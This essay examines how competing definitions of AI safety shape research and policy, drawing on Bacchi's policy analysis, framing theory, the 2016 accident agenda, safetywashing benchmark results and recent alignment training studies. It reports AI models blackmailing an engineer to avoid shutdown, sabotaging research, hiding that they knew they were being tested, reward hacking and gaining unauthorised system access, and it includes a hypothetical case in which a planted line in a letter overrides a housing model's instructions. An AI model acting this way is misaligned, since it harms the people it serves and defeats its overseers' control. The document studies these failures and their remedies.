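# How definitions of AI safety steer research and policy

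## How a proposed remedy defines the problem

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence, but the term has no settled meaning. Machine-learning researchers have used it to mean preventing accidents, or getting powerful systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. Governments have used it to mean stopping people from using AI to cause a catastrophe, and protecting national security. Other writers want it to cover every harm AI causes, or all efforts to govern how AI changes society. Each meaning makes some remedies look natural and leaves others out.

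Suppose a city housing office uses an AI model to read applications for help with rent. One large landlord ends every letter with the line "Disregard all previous applications from this tenant." The model takes the line as an instruction and closes the files of four hundred families.

An engineer calls this a design fault because the model cannot reliably distinguish the text it should read from the instructions it should follow. The engineer wants to retrain the model and test it on more letters. A security officer calls it a vulnerability, since someone else could do on purpose what a landlord did by accident. The officer wants filters on incoming documents and a team paid to attack the system. A lawyer for the families calls it an injustice because people lost rent money over a sentence their landlord wrote, and no human read their files. The lawyer wants back payments, a right of appeal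 and perhaps an end to automated refusals.

People could agree on every line of the system's log and still want different remedies. If the city has money for only one, its choice will show what it thinks the problem is. Giving the families a right of appeal would leave the model as easy to fool as before, and they would still have no such right if the city only retrained the model.

### Reading a policy backwards

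Carol Bacchi, a political scientist at the University of Adelaide, built a method of policy analysis called "What's the Problem Represented to be?", or WPR. Its premise, stated in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach* (Bacchi, 2012), is that "what one proposes to do about something reveals what one thinks is problematic". WPR starts with a proposed remedy and works back to its "problem representation", the account of what is wrong that the remedy takes for granted. Analysts often go in the other direction, starting with a problem and asking whether a policy solves it.

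Bacchi's usual illustration is training programmes for women, an example she admits in *Why does WPR start from "proposals"?* is somewhat overworked. An organisation wants more women in positions of influence, so it offers them courses. Offering courses implies that the problem is women's lack of training, even if nobody has said so or thought it through.

That is the answer to the first of six questions, which in plain words run as follows:

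1. What does the proposal treat as the problem?
2. What assumptions does that rest on?
3. How did this way of seeing the problem come about?
4. What does it leave unproblematic, and could people think about the problem differently?
5. What effects does it have?
6. How and where have people produced, spread and defended it, and how have others disputed or replaced it, or how could they?

Bacchi's *Blending approaches?* lists the assumptions behind the courses, starting with the idea that human beings acquire skills, which comes from psychological theories of development. The belief that women in particular lack some skills builds on that idea. For Question 3, the analyst traces the history of such ideas. For Question 4, the analyst examines what the courses leave alone, which here would include the employer's promotion rules and the people who apply them.

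For Question 5, Bacchi (2021) distinguishes three kinds of effect. Discursive effects are limits on what people can talk about as relevant. If the organisation discusses promotion only in terms of courses, a complaint about biased interviewers seems irrelevant. "Subjectification" is her word for how a policy shapes the way people understand themselves. A woman passed over for promotion, for example, may conclude that she is underqualified. Lived effects are material, such as the evenings she spends in class. Question 6 would then cover the consultants who sell the courses and the women who say they already had the skills.

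The list ends with an instruction to apply its questions to your own proposals. For years this instruction stood unnumbered beneath the questions and readers overlooked it, so Bacchi and her co-author Sue Goodwin made it "Step 7" in 2016. The lawyer in the housing case would have to follow it too. Proposing a right of appeal represents the problem as a lack of recourse, and assumes that a family behind on its rent has the time and knowledge to appeal.

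Bacchi defines proposals broadly. A tax cut is one, but so is a preamble that praises social cohesion, because, she argues, it implies that cohesion needs bolstering. She and Goodwin extend the idea to buildings, arguing that a fenced school on enclosed land embodies a view of what is wrong with the young people inside it. By the same reasoning, the name of a government institute and the list of tests that an AI company runs before a release are also proposals. Bao-Chau Pham and Sarah Davies applied the method to the European Union's AI Act in a 2024 study that Bacchi recommends.

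The questions are harder to apply in practice than the list suggests. A single document can contain several problem representations, sometimes one inside another. When the World Health Organization treats alcohol consumption as a problem, it defends the claim by pointing to "alcohol problems", a catch-all category of medical and social conditions that Bacchi thinks needs the same questioning. Bacchi also concedes that choosing which documents to read is itself an act of interpretation, so two careful analysts who choose different documents can reach different results.

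### Framing, and who gets the blame

Communication scholars have long called something similar "framing". *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. The selection promotes a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy, and sometimes all four. For example, American news coverage that used the Cold War frame presented certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems. It blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

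What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman observes that in the American debate before the 1991 war with Iraq, news coverage offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions now with war likely later. Politicians and commentators argued hard over which to choose, and an argument like this can make a debate look wide open even when the frame excludes other options. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the frame, so journalists did not treat it as news, few people took it up, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it.

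Deborah Stone, an American political scientist, concentrated on cause and blame. Her 1989 article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, the usual reference, sorts the stories people tell about public problems into four kinds. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* sets these out with examples. In an accidental story, harm comes from nature or luck, as with a hurricane, and nobody is at fault. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly did harm, as when cigarette makers kept selling after they had evidence that smoking was dangerous. In a mechanical story, people cause harm through a machine or through an official who follows a rule to the letter. When Hawaii sent out a false missile alert in 2018, a person had made the mistake, but officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the slow correction. In an inadvertent story, a well-meant act turns out badly. The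 No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, which aimed to close gaps in American pupils' achievement, also led schools to teach to the test.

Blame for the same harm can shift over time. *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of newspaper coverage, follows measles through three of these stories. Just after the vaccine arrived, newspapers presented the disease as an accident of nature that people could now avoid. Later, they said it persisted because some parents did not understand vaccination and some politicians had cut budgets without seeing the consequences. Most recently, they blamed people who deliberately spread or believed misinformation.

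The same categories apply to the housing office. The engineer tells a mechanical story, and the security officer tells an intentional one about a culprit no one has found yet. The lawyer's story is inadvertent if the office didn't know about the fault, but a memo showing that managers knew would make it intentional, even though the closed files would be the same.

The more reliable way to tell a frame from a problem representation is by what the analyst studies, which is emphasis in a text for a frame and the proposed remedy for a problem representation. If a senator gives a speech entirely about human extinction and then votes for a bill that pays for chip factories, the speech frames AI as a threat to the species, while the bill represents the problem as a shortage of chips. In *The Ethics of Problem Representation*, Bacchi distinguishes the two mainly by intention. Much of framing theory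 deals with people who frame an issue strategically, to reach a goal or settle a dispute, whereas she looks for assumptions that nobody chose. This distinction is less clear-cut because Entman allows that communicators also frame things unconsciously.

From here on, "framing" means presenting an issue, often on purpose, so that certain causes, culprits and remedies stand out. "Problem representation" means what a remedy takes for granted, whether or not anyone intended it.

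### Two objections to the method

Many critics complain that WPR ignores what policymakers are trying to do. This objection comes especially from ethnographers, who study policy by observing the people who make it and carry it out. They point out that lobbyists and officials act on purpose, and that the officials who implement a policy can change which problem it ends up addressing.

In *WPR and “intentionality”* (2026), Bacchi replies that these critics picture a person who has fully formed motives and then uses language. Following the French philosopher Michel Foucault, she thinks that people use accepted bodies of knowledge, such as psychology and economics, and are also partly formed by them. Each time someone ticks "male" or "female" on a form, for example, the form helps to make the category it records. She therefore asks what it was possible to say in a given setting and leaves motives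 to others. She does not call questions about motive useless, and she grants that questions remain about how particular actors steer policy and manipulate legal processes.

A method that sets motives aside loses a lot on a subject like AI safety. When a company drafts the definition that will later bind it, what the company wanted helps explain the definition. Evidence of what it wanted has to come from letters, votes, budgets and public statements.

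Another complaint is that WPR doesn't establish which representation is correct or what to do. The policy scholar G. C. Savage, whom Bacchi quotes, remarks that "at the end of the day all policy makers must do something". Hoppe, another critic, goes further and reads WPR as a reason to reject any government reform as a performance, which Bacchi calls a misrepresentation. Her own work on equal pay shows what she thinks the method is for. "Equal pay for equal work" treats the problem as discrimination by employers. "Comparable worth", meaning equal pay for work of equal value, treats it as the low value that society puts on jobs where women are concentrated, such as caring. Raising wages across the board treats it as the exploitation of workers in general. Bacchi recommends none of the three for all cases, but she points to an Australian project that questioned the ranking of jobs itself, an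 option that is easy to miss when considering only the other three. In her view, researchers who rush to endorse a reform may carry over assumptions they ought to question.

Bacchi also rejects the view that any account is as good as another. She argues that representations have consequences for people's lives and can be judged by them. This helps only up to a point, because she leaves open which consequences count as bad, and in her account of rival methods she is wary of the idea of neutral "evidence". Yet some of the disagreement among the engineer, the security officer and the lawyer is clearly a matter of evidence. A day of testing would show how often the model obeys stray sentences, and the office's records would show whether any family got a hearing. An analyst can use WPR to raise both questions but needs this kind of evidence to answer them.

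The method comes with a stronger philosophical claim, that there are no "problems" as such, only representations of them. A reader can use the method without accepting this claim, though Bacchi would object. She praises two articles from 2025 but faults them for sliding into talk of how people *see* a problem that already exists. For AI, talking this way seems reasonable. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, the pathogen is dangerous however the government describes the problem. How people describe the danger still affects whether they restrict the model, guard laboratory supplies or build up hospitals.

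### Why a presupposition is weaker than a cause

WPR shows what a policy presupposes, but not that the presupposition caused the policy. Bacchi says she asks how a policy was possible, never why it happened, because "why" suggests a causal claim.

The problem a remedy implies may not be the reason it was chosen. Suppose the housing office hires a security team. If we infer the problem from the remedy, the closed files are a security problem. But the city may have had a security budget left over in June and no money for a tribunal, so the office chose the remedy to fit the money available and described the problem afterwards. Or the head of security may have wanted a bigger team for years and called the failure an attack risk to get one. We would infer the same problem in each case, so the inference can't show why the office hired the team.

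However, Bacchi sometimes uses causal language. She writes in the 2012 chapter that policies produce problems with meanings "that affect what gets done or not done", and her Question 5 is about effects. In ordinary English those are causal claims, and they need evidence about what came first, what else was going on, and what happened in similar places where people used a different definition. Entman makes a similar point about framing, noting that a frame's presence in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anybody. In the measles study, newspapers moved towards blaming individuals, which Stone regarded as the typical conservative story. Over the same period, American vaccination policy moved in a liberal direction, with a larger federal role.

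Step 7 also applies to this report. Anyone who studies definitions represents the problem as one of definition, and will be tempted to see definitions as the cause of changes that came from a budget or an election.

### The vocabulary of AI safety

A single term can imply a diagnosis of a problem. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, notes that a frame is especially powerful once it is part of an accepted phrase such as "affirmative action", because a speaker who uses other words risks seeming unreliable or incomprehensible to the audience. Several AI safety terms also have a frame built into them.

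Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its designers or users intend. Some writers use the word more broadly to mean agreement with human values. A model that faithfully serves a housing office that wants to refuse as many families as possible is aligned in the narrow sense but badly misaligned in the broad one. Someone who proves the narrow claim and then takes credit for the broad one is equivocating, or using one word in two senses within the same argument. Laws and official mandates can also equivocate in this way.

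Researchers commonly sort harms by how they arise. An accident is harm from a system that fails, as when the model closes the files. This differs from Stone's accidental story, in which nobody is at fault, because people designed the system and chose to use it. Misuse is harm by a person who uses the system for bad ends, such as a swindler who plants sentences in rival tenants' paperwork. Structural risk comes from the way AI changes incentives and institutions. If cities that automate refusals save money, and their neighbours copy them to keep up, families can end up worse off even though every model works as intended and no one means any harm. Engineers can repair a faulty model and police can pursue a swindler, but neither can do much about the pressure on cities to copy their neighbours.

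Definitions of risk also differ in the size of the harm they cover. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, which laws and company policies often define by a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Any existential disaster would also be catastrophic, but a disaster that killed a million people would not necessarily be existential. Both definitions exclude harm to four hundred families who cannot pay their rent, however unjustly they were treated.

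Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change as the technology improves. A rule that applies only to frontier AI treats the danger as coming from what a model can do. The housing office may well be using an old, cheap system that such a rule would not cover. Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and people use them to judge its risk. They suit problems within the model itself, but they will not reveal that the office has nobody to answer the telephone.

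An intervention, finally, is anything people do about the problem: a research programme, a grant, a test, a law or a new institution.

### Questions for each case

Bacchi's list, with the causal question added, comes down to this when someone proposes, adopts or changes a definition of AI safety:

- Who did it, and what intervention came with it?
- Reading back from that intervention, what must be wrong with the world for it to make sense?
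- What does that account take for granted, and where did it come from?
- Which harms, people and remedies does it leave out, and who has objected?
- What did people go on to research, fund, test or legislate?
- Is there evidence that the definition led to those choices, or would money, events or politics have produced them anyway?
- Does "safety", or any other key word, change its meaning along the way?

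## Safety as preventing accidents in machine learning: the 2016 agenda and alignment

In June 2016, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley proposed a meaning for AI safety that machine-learning engineers could work with. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". An accident occurs when a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only vaguely, and the system built for it does something harmful that the designer did not expect.

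Many researchers at the time did not want to discuss long-term dangers. Conn (2016) recalled in the *Transcript* of an interview with Amodei that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Much of the public discussion, however, was about superintelligent machines. Olah (2016), announcing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". The paper offered problems that people could start experimenting on immediately, and argued that they could discuss accidents usefully without invoking extreme scenarios.

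### Five ways for a cleaning robot to go wrong

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example. The designer may give the robot the wrong objective, or a good objective that is impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, the robot may learn badly, because its training data are poor or its model is too simple.

The first of the five problems is negative side effects. Suppose the designer rewards the robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The reward depends only on the box, so the robot loses no reward by knocking over the vase. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the office also has sockets, walls and many other things the robot could damage, and nobody can list them all.

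Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest penalising change in general. The crudest way is to measure the distance between the room's current state and its starting state, written d(sᵢ, s₀). A robot trained like this would resist changes made by anyone, including the people who work there. A better method would compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but standing still isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as staying the same or as constantly changing.

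Another idea is to penalise "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent can control what happens around it. This would discourage the robot from taking a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, because the robot can either press it or not.

Reward hacking means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its cameras, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes can make new ones. If a designer notices that clean offices use a lot of bleach and rewards the robot for using it, the robot could pour bleach down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the idea from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

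Amodei and colleagues attribute these cases to general causes, such as rewards that depend on what the robot can see, rather than to the incompetence of individual designers. They consider those causes a proper subject for research. They suggest capping the reward, or having a second system search for situations that the robot scores highly and a person would not. They also suggest "trip wires", which are weaknesses left in on purpose to detect a system that exploits them.

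Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system when its true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate often. Ideally, a cleaning robot's reward would depend on how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody will do that for every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep mobile phones, but it can't ask about every object it finds. One proposal is to show the robot its true reward only occasionally and let it learn which of the easier signals predict that reward the rest of the time. Researchers could try this on Atari games, with an agent that sees its score only a handful of times.

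The last two problems arise during learning. Safe exploration means trying things out without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but never by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distributional shift happens when a system meets conditions unlike those it trained on, as when a robot that learned to clean offices goes to work on a factory floor. These errors are especially bad when the system gives no sign of them. The engineer in the housing office would probably classify the four hundred closed cases as distributional shift, since few landlords write letters like that one.

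### The designer's problem

If accidents come from poor design, better reward functions, better training and more testing are sensible remedies. On this account, the designer is at fault and a machine-learning researcher can help. In Stone's terms, this account combines a mechanical story with an inadvertent one, because a machine does the damage and the person behind it meant well.

Misuse falls outside the definition. If a manager uses the robot's cameras to time employees' breaks, that is not an accident, because the robot is doing what the manager wants. The agenda also offers little on whether anyone should build the robot, who buys it, or what happens to the human cleaners. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but that their own subject was a different class of problem.

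"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" noted that public discussions often used "AI safety" for the reduction of accident risk, and it adopted the phrase in its title. Someone who came to the field through the paper could easily mistake reducing accident risk for all of making AI safe.

In *AI Development for the Public Interest*, Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021) compared AI safety with research on fairness and on machines that work alongside people. They argued that researchers in each field claimed authority over a public problem by presenting it as one that technical work could solve. Oddly, they associated safety research with the fear of extinction, and the term "accident" with people who work on robots and self-driving cars. In their view, at least, the field had moved away from the 2016 definition within five years.

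Even accidents may not be preventable through design alone. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, points out that safety is expensive. Keeping a human in charge of a system's decisions, for instance, costs more and more. When safety means a lower risk of human extinction, everyone benefits, so no single company has enough reason to pay for it. Manufacturers might therefore not use even an excellent method for protecting vases.

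### From "safety" to "alignment"

David Krueger, who has long worked on existential risk from AI, has written a two-part history of the field's vocabulary. He says people worried about that risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern respectable, by grouping it with problems such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. He gives *Concrete Problems* as an example. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he says "alignment" then meant the hard technical part, which was making a system share your goals so closely that you can safely delegate to it.

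The terms "safety" and "alignment" have since nearly swapped meanings. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, Krueger wrote that "alignment" was the more specific term for work on existential risk. More recently, a researcher told him that they worked on alignment and had nothing to do with safety, which they considered wilder. Krueger's account of people's motives is one participant's recollection. Olah gave precision as the motive in 2016, and both explanations could be true.

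People at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless the field changes course, objected to the term "safety" because it invites people to solve an easier problem. A machine that does nothing useful is perfectly safe. The hard part, in MIRI's view, is building a system that is safe and also powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Under one standard used there, a system is safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The people who proposed this standard did not expect the world to meet it, even though it sounds lax.

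Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, gave a definition of alignment that many others adopted. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He compares it to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant can misunderstand or fail and still be aligned. Christiano treats working out what is right as a separate problem.

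The two definitions classify some failures differently. Suppose one robot breaks a vase because it misjudged the width of a doorway, and another breaks one because its reward function includes no penalty for breaking vases. Both are accidents under the 2016 definition, but only the second robot is misaligned under Christiano's, because the first was trying to do what its owner wanted.

Christiano said that his definition was narrower than others in use. Carroll (2018), in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches*, found no single accepted definition in the literature, although Christiano's had gained some support. In 2021, Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that "intent alignment" would be a more specific term.

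Christiano did not always use the narrower sense of alignment. *AI alignment topics*, his undated call for research proposals, defines alignment as building systems "which robustly advance human interests", which is closer to the broad sense. The call limits funding to work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, and that addresses existential risk from AI's irreversible unintended effects on society rather than short-term problems. This definition directly shaped what applicants had to argue, though that does not show what they would have studied without it.

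Critics have objected to the idea of alignment as well as to its vagueness. An article in The Conversation, published as Britain was preparing its AI safety summit, argued that treating alignment as a technical problem lets technologists decide which risks and values matter. It argued that this approach also presents AI companies as protectors against rogue machines, although they are building machines that may do harm. According to the article, alignment research overlooks problems such as exploited labour, misappropriated data and authoritarian surveillance. The objection is strongest against people who say "human values" but mean their own company's choices. Christiano's narrow definition at least makes it clear that the operator's wishes are the ones that count.

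### When a better product counts as safety work

Preventing accidents can also make a product easier to sell, since more offices will buy a robot that doesn't break vases. Amodei and colleagues saw no conflict in this, and expected progress on accidents to lead to "increasingly useful" systems. In 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes its alignment team's job as keeping models "helpful, honest, and harmless", and helpfulness is what customers pay for. A researcher who makes a model better at following instructions can therefore correctly report progress on alignment, in one sense of the word. Concluding from this that the model has become less dangerous confuses that sense with another.

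In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often safety benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to report progress, really measure general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of ability in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale, then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its "capabilities score".

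They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. The researchers called anything below 40% low. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. In these selected results, a higher score always means a safer model.

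| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer; used to measure alignment | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in research on scalable oversight | 77.7% |
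| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text designed to defeat safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks rose closely with general ability. They also rose with the computing power used in training, so a company could train a bigger model and announce its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The results are particularly awkward for scalable oversight, which in 2016 meant getting a robot to respect people's wishes even when nobody had time to check. By 2024, researchers were studying it with science exams.

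Greater ability did not help everywhere. The more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the topic. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where it claims to be 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score adds a penalty for miscalibration to an accuracy-related term, which shrinks as a confident model gets more answers right. If one perfectly calibrated model is always 70% sure and another is always 99% sure, the accuracy-related term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for the first and 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, for the second. The second model therefore looks far better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy,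 while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

Ren and colleagues give three reasons why capability research passes for safety research. Companies want good publicity, applicants want grants from funders who care about safety, and people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research. They write that some of these papers are "one reframing and a new author list away" from being ordinary capabilities work. They did not test the three explanations, and the correlations can't show that anyone meant to mislead.

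A high correlation with capabilities also doesn't make a property unimportant. If the housing office buys a bigger model and it misreads fewer letters, fewer families lose their rent money. Ren and colleagues argue that if ordinary progress will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on something else. They propose to define AI safety in machine learning as a set of research goals that measurement can separate from general progress in capabilities. This definition is aimed at misdirected work and undeserved credit. It also means that a problem can drop out of AI safety when larger models start to solve it. This seems to have happened to some robustness tests, which may have measured something distinct from ability in earlier models but mostly tracked ability by 2024.

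The models in that study are now long out of date, and measuring safety has become harder in new ways. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) that some evaluations use only a fraction of the computing power of real deployments. On other benchmarks, models have overtaken the experts who grade them. A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes cases, found before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, in which the model believed it was being evaluated and did not say so. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses the same worry about fixed tests, which the company supplements with monitoring during training and use, and with auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. A good safety score might have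 reflected general ability in 2024, and by 2026 it might also have reflected the model's awareness of being tested.

### Training on the test

In 2025, Anthropic researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This was deliberate framing, though the company's researchers then used the same kind of test to measure whether their training worked.

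Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models had failed. Their explanation is close to the problem of distributional shift in the 2016 agenda. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, but in the test the model acted on its own using software tools. They think the model fell back on what it had learned from general text, including science fiction about dangerous machines, because the conditions were unfamiliar. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

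The researchers tried the obvious remedy of training on dilemmas like those in the test. They generated thousands of dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced transcripts in which the assistant more often explained its ethical reasons, and training on the best version of these lowered the rate to about 3%. The rate fell to about 1% with almost three times as much data, about 85 million tokens (fragments of words).

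In another dataset, which looked much less like the test, the user has the ethical dilemma and Claude only gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as the 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated assessment. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%.

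Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of two released models that had some training on the test itself, almost never committed blackmail in the test. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it. The developers had run into Goodhart's law, which the example of the robot with the bleach had illustrated ten years earlier.

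The remedy is still better training, so the problem is still a fault in how the developer made the system. But the developer now writes a description of good character instead of a reward for a clean office. The meaning of "alignment" has also changed again. In the advice data, a user could often get what they want by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the right answer is the one that fits the constitution. The standard is therefore a document written by the company, whereas Christiano's standard was what the operator wants. The experiments show how to bring a model closer to such a document, but they don't address who should write it.

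This continuity may come from the people involved rather than the 2016 definition. Chris Olah worked on both papers, and Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic. They may have kept looking for the same kind of solution whatever they called it.

### A shorter horizon

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to completely understand the mechanisms inside neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December) that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. It is also studying models' thinking at less detailed levels.

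The earlier programme made sense if the problem was that nobody understood neural networks, but the new one treats the problem as misbehaviour in current models that their developers can't see or explain. A complete account of a network might eventually be more useful, but a team with 18 months to show results has good reason to prefer a monitor that catches some bad behaviour now. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, trained one model to describe another's internal activity in writing, and a second to reconstruct the activity from that description. This training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

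Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has also proved hard, while translating its activity into text is going well.

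Real incidents have also created safety work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as well as unauthorised actions online during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models' alignment. One fault was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, like the robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. In the three cases, a misconfigured test environment had also let the models reach the internet while they were intentionally being run without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Better objectives might have restrained the models, but somebody also needed to check the test environment.

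The incidents can't fully explain the new priorities across the field. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already announced a similar change in December 2025. Smith and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes it as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. Both teams may have been responding to disappointing results from the older approach, or to the same rapid progress in AI. A shorter horizon makes near-term tools more attractive, and researchers accept that horizon more easily when the tools succeed.

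In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) thought most current models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones. For someone with that view, studying today's misbehaviour is useful mainly if the lessons carry over to stronger systems. If those systems are ten years away, the teams' choice may have meant giving up research that had time to succeed, but a complete theory of neural networks would probably have been too late for systems that arrive within the 18 months.

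## Two research fields: AI safety and AI ethics

Researchers who work on better objectives, training and monitoring treat the AI system as the thing that needs fixing. Those who work under the name "AI ethics" usually start with the society that builds the system and the people affected by its decisions.

Suppose that for twenty years the clerks in a housing office refused applicants from one poor district more often than others, and the office then trains a model on their decisions. The model learns the pattern and continues it. An AI ethics researcher would see the model as reproducing an injustice, while someone looking for a system out of control might find nothing wrong with it, since it does what its designers trained it to do.

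Fear of losing control of machines is much older than AI safety as a research field. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. AI ethics draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) contrasts alignment as a problem of control with alignment as a problem of justice.

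The two accounts lead to different methods. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers often involve the people affected by a system in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method absent from the ethics papers. Both fields try to explain what models do. Ethics researchers do this so that someone is accountable when a system fails, and would want the housing office to tell a family why it refused them. Safety researchers do it to prevent the failure, and would look for whatever makes the model obey a landlord's letter.

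The fields also publish in different places. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, which both began in 2018. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they collected most of the safety papers from 35 laboratories and several individual researchers.

### Building a field outside the universities

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) begins with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus group and reads *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human intelligence, then finds online forums about the future of AI. The student later takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums.

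Ahmed and colleagues call the people on this path an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues examined four activities that sustain the community: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

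In 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work relevant to its assumptions about the future of AI. FTX then went bankrupt, which made payment unlikely. A note on the announcement suggested that entrants try a contest that the foundation Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023. That contest drew 135 submissions, and its first prizes were $50,000 (Schukraft, 2023). Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 to a forecasting group because it wanted challenges to the worldview behind its AI grants.

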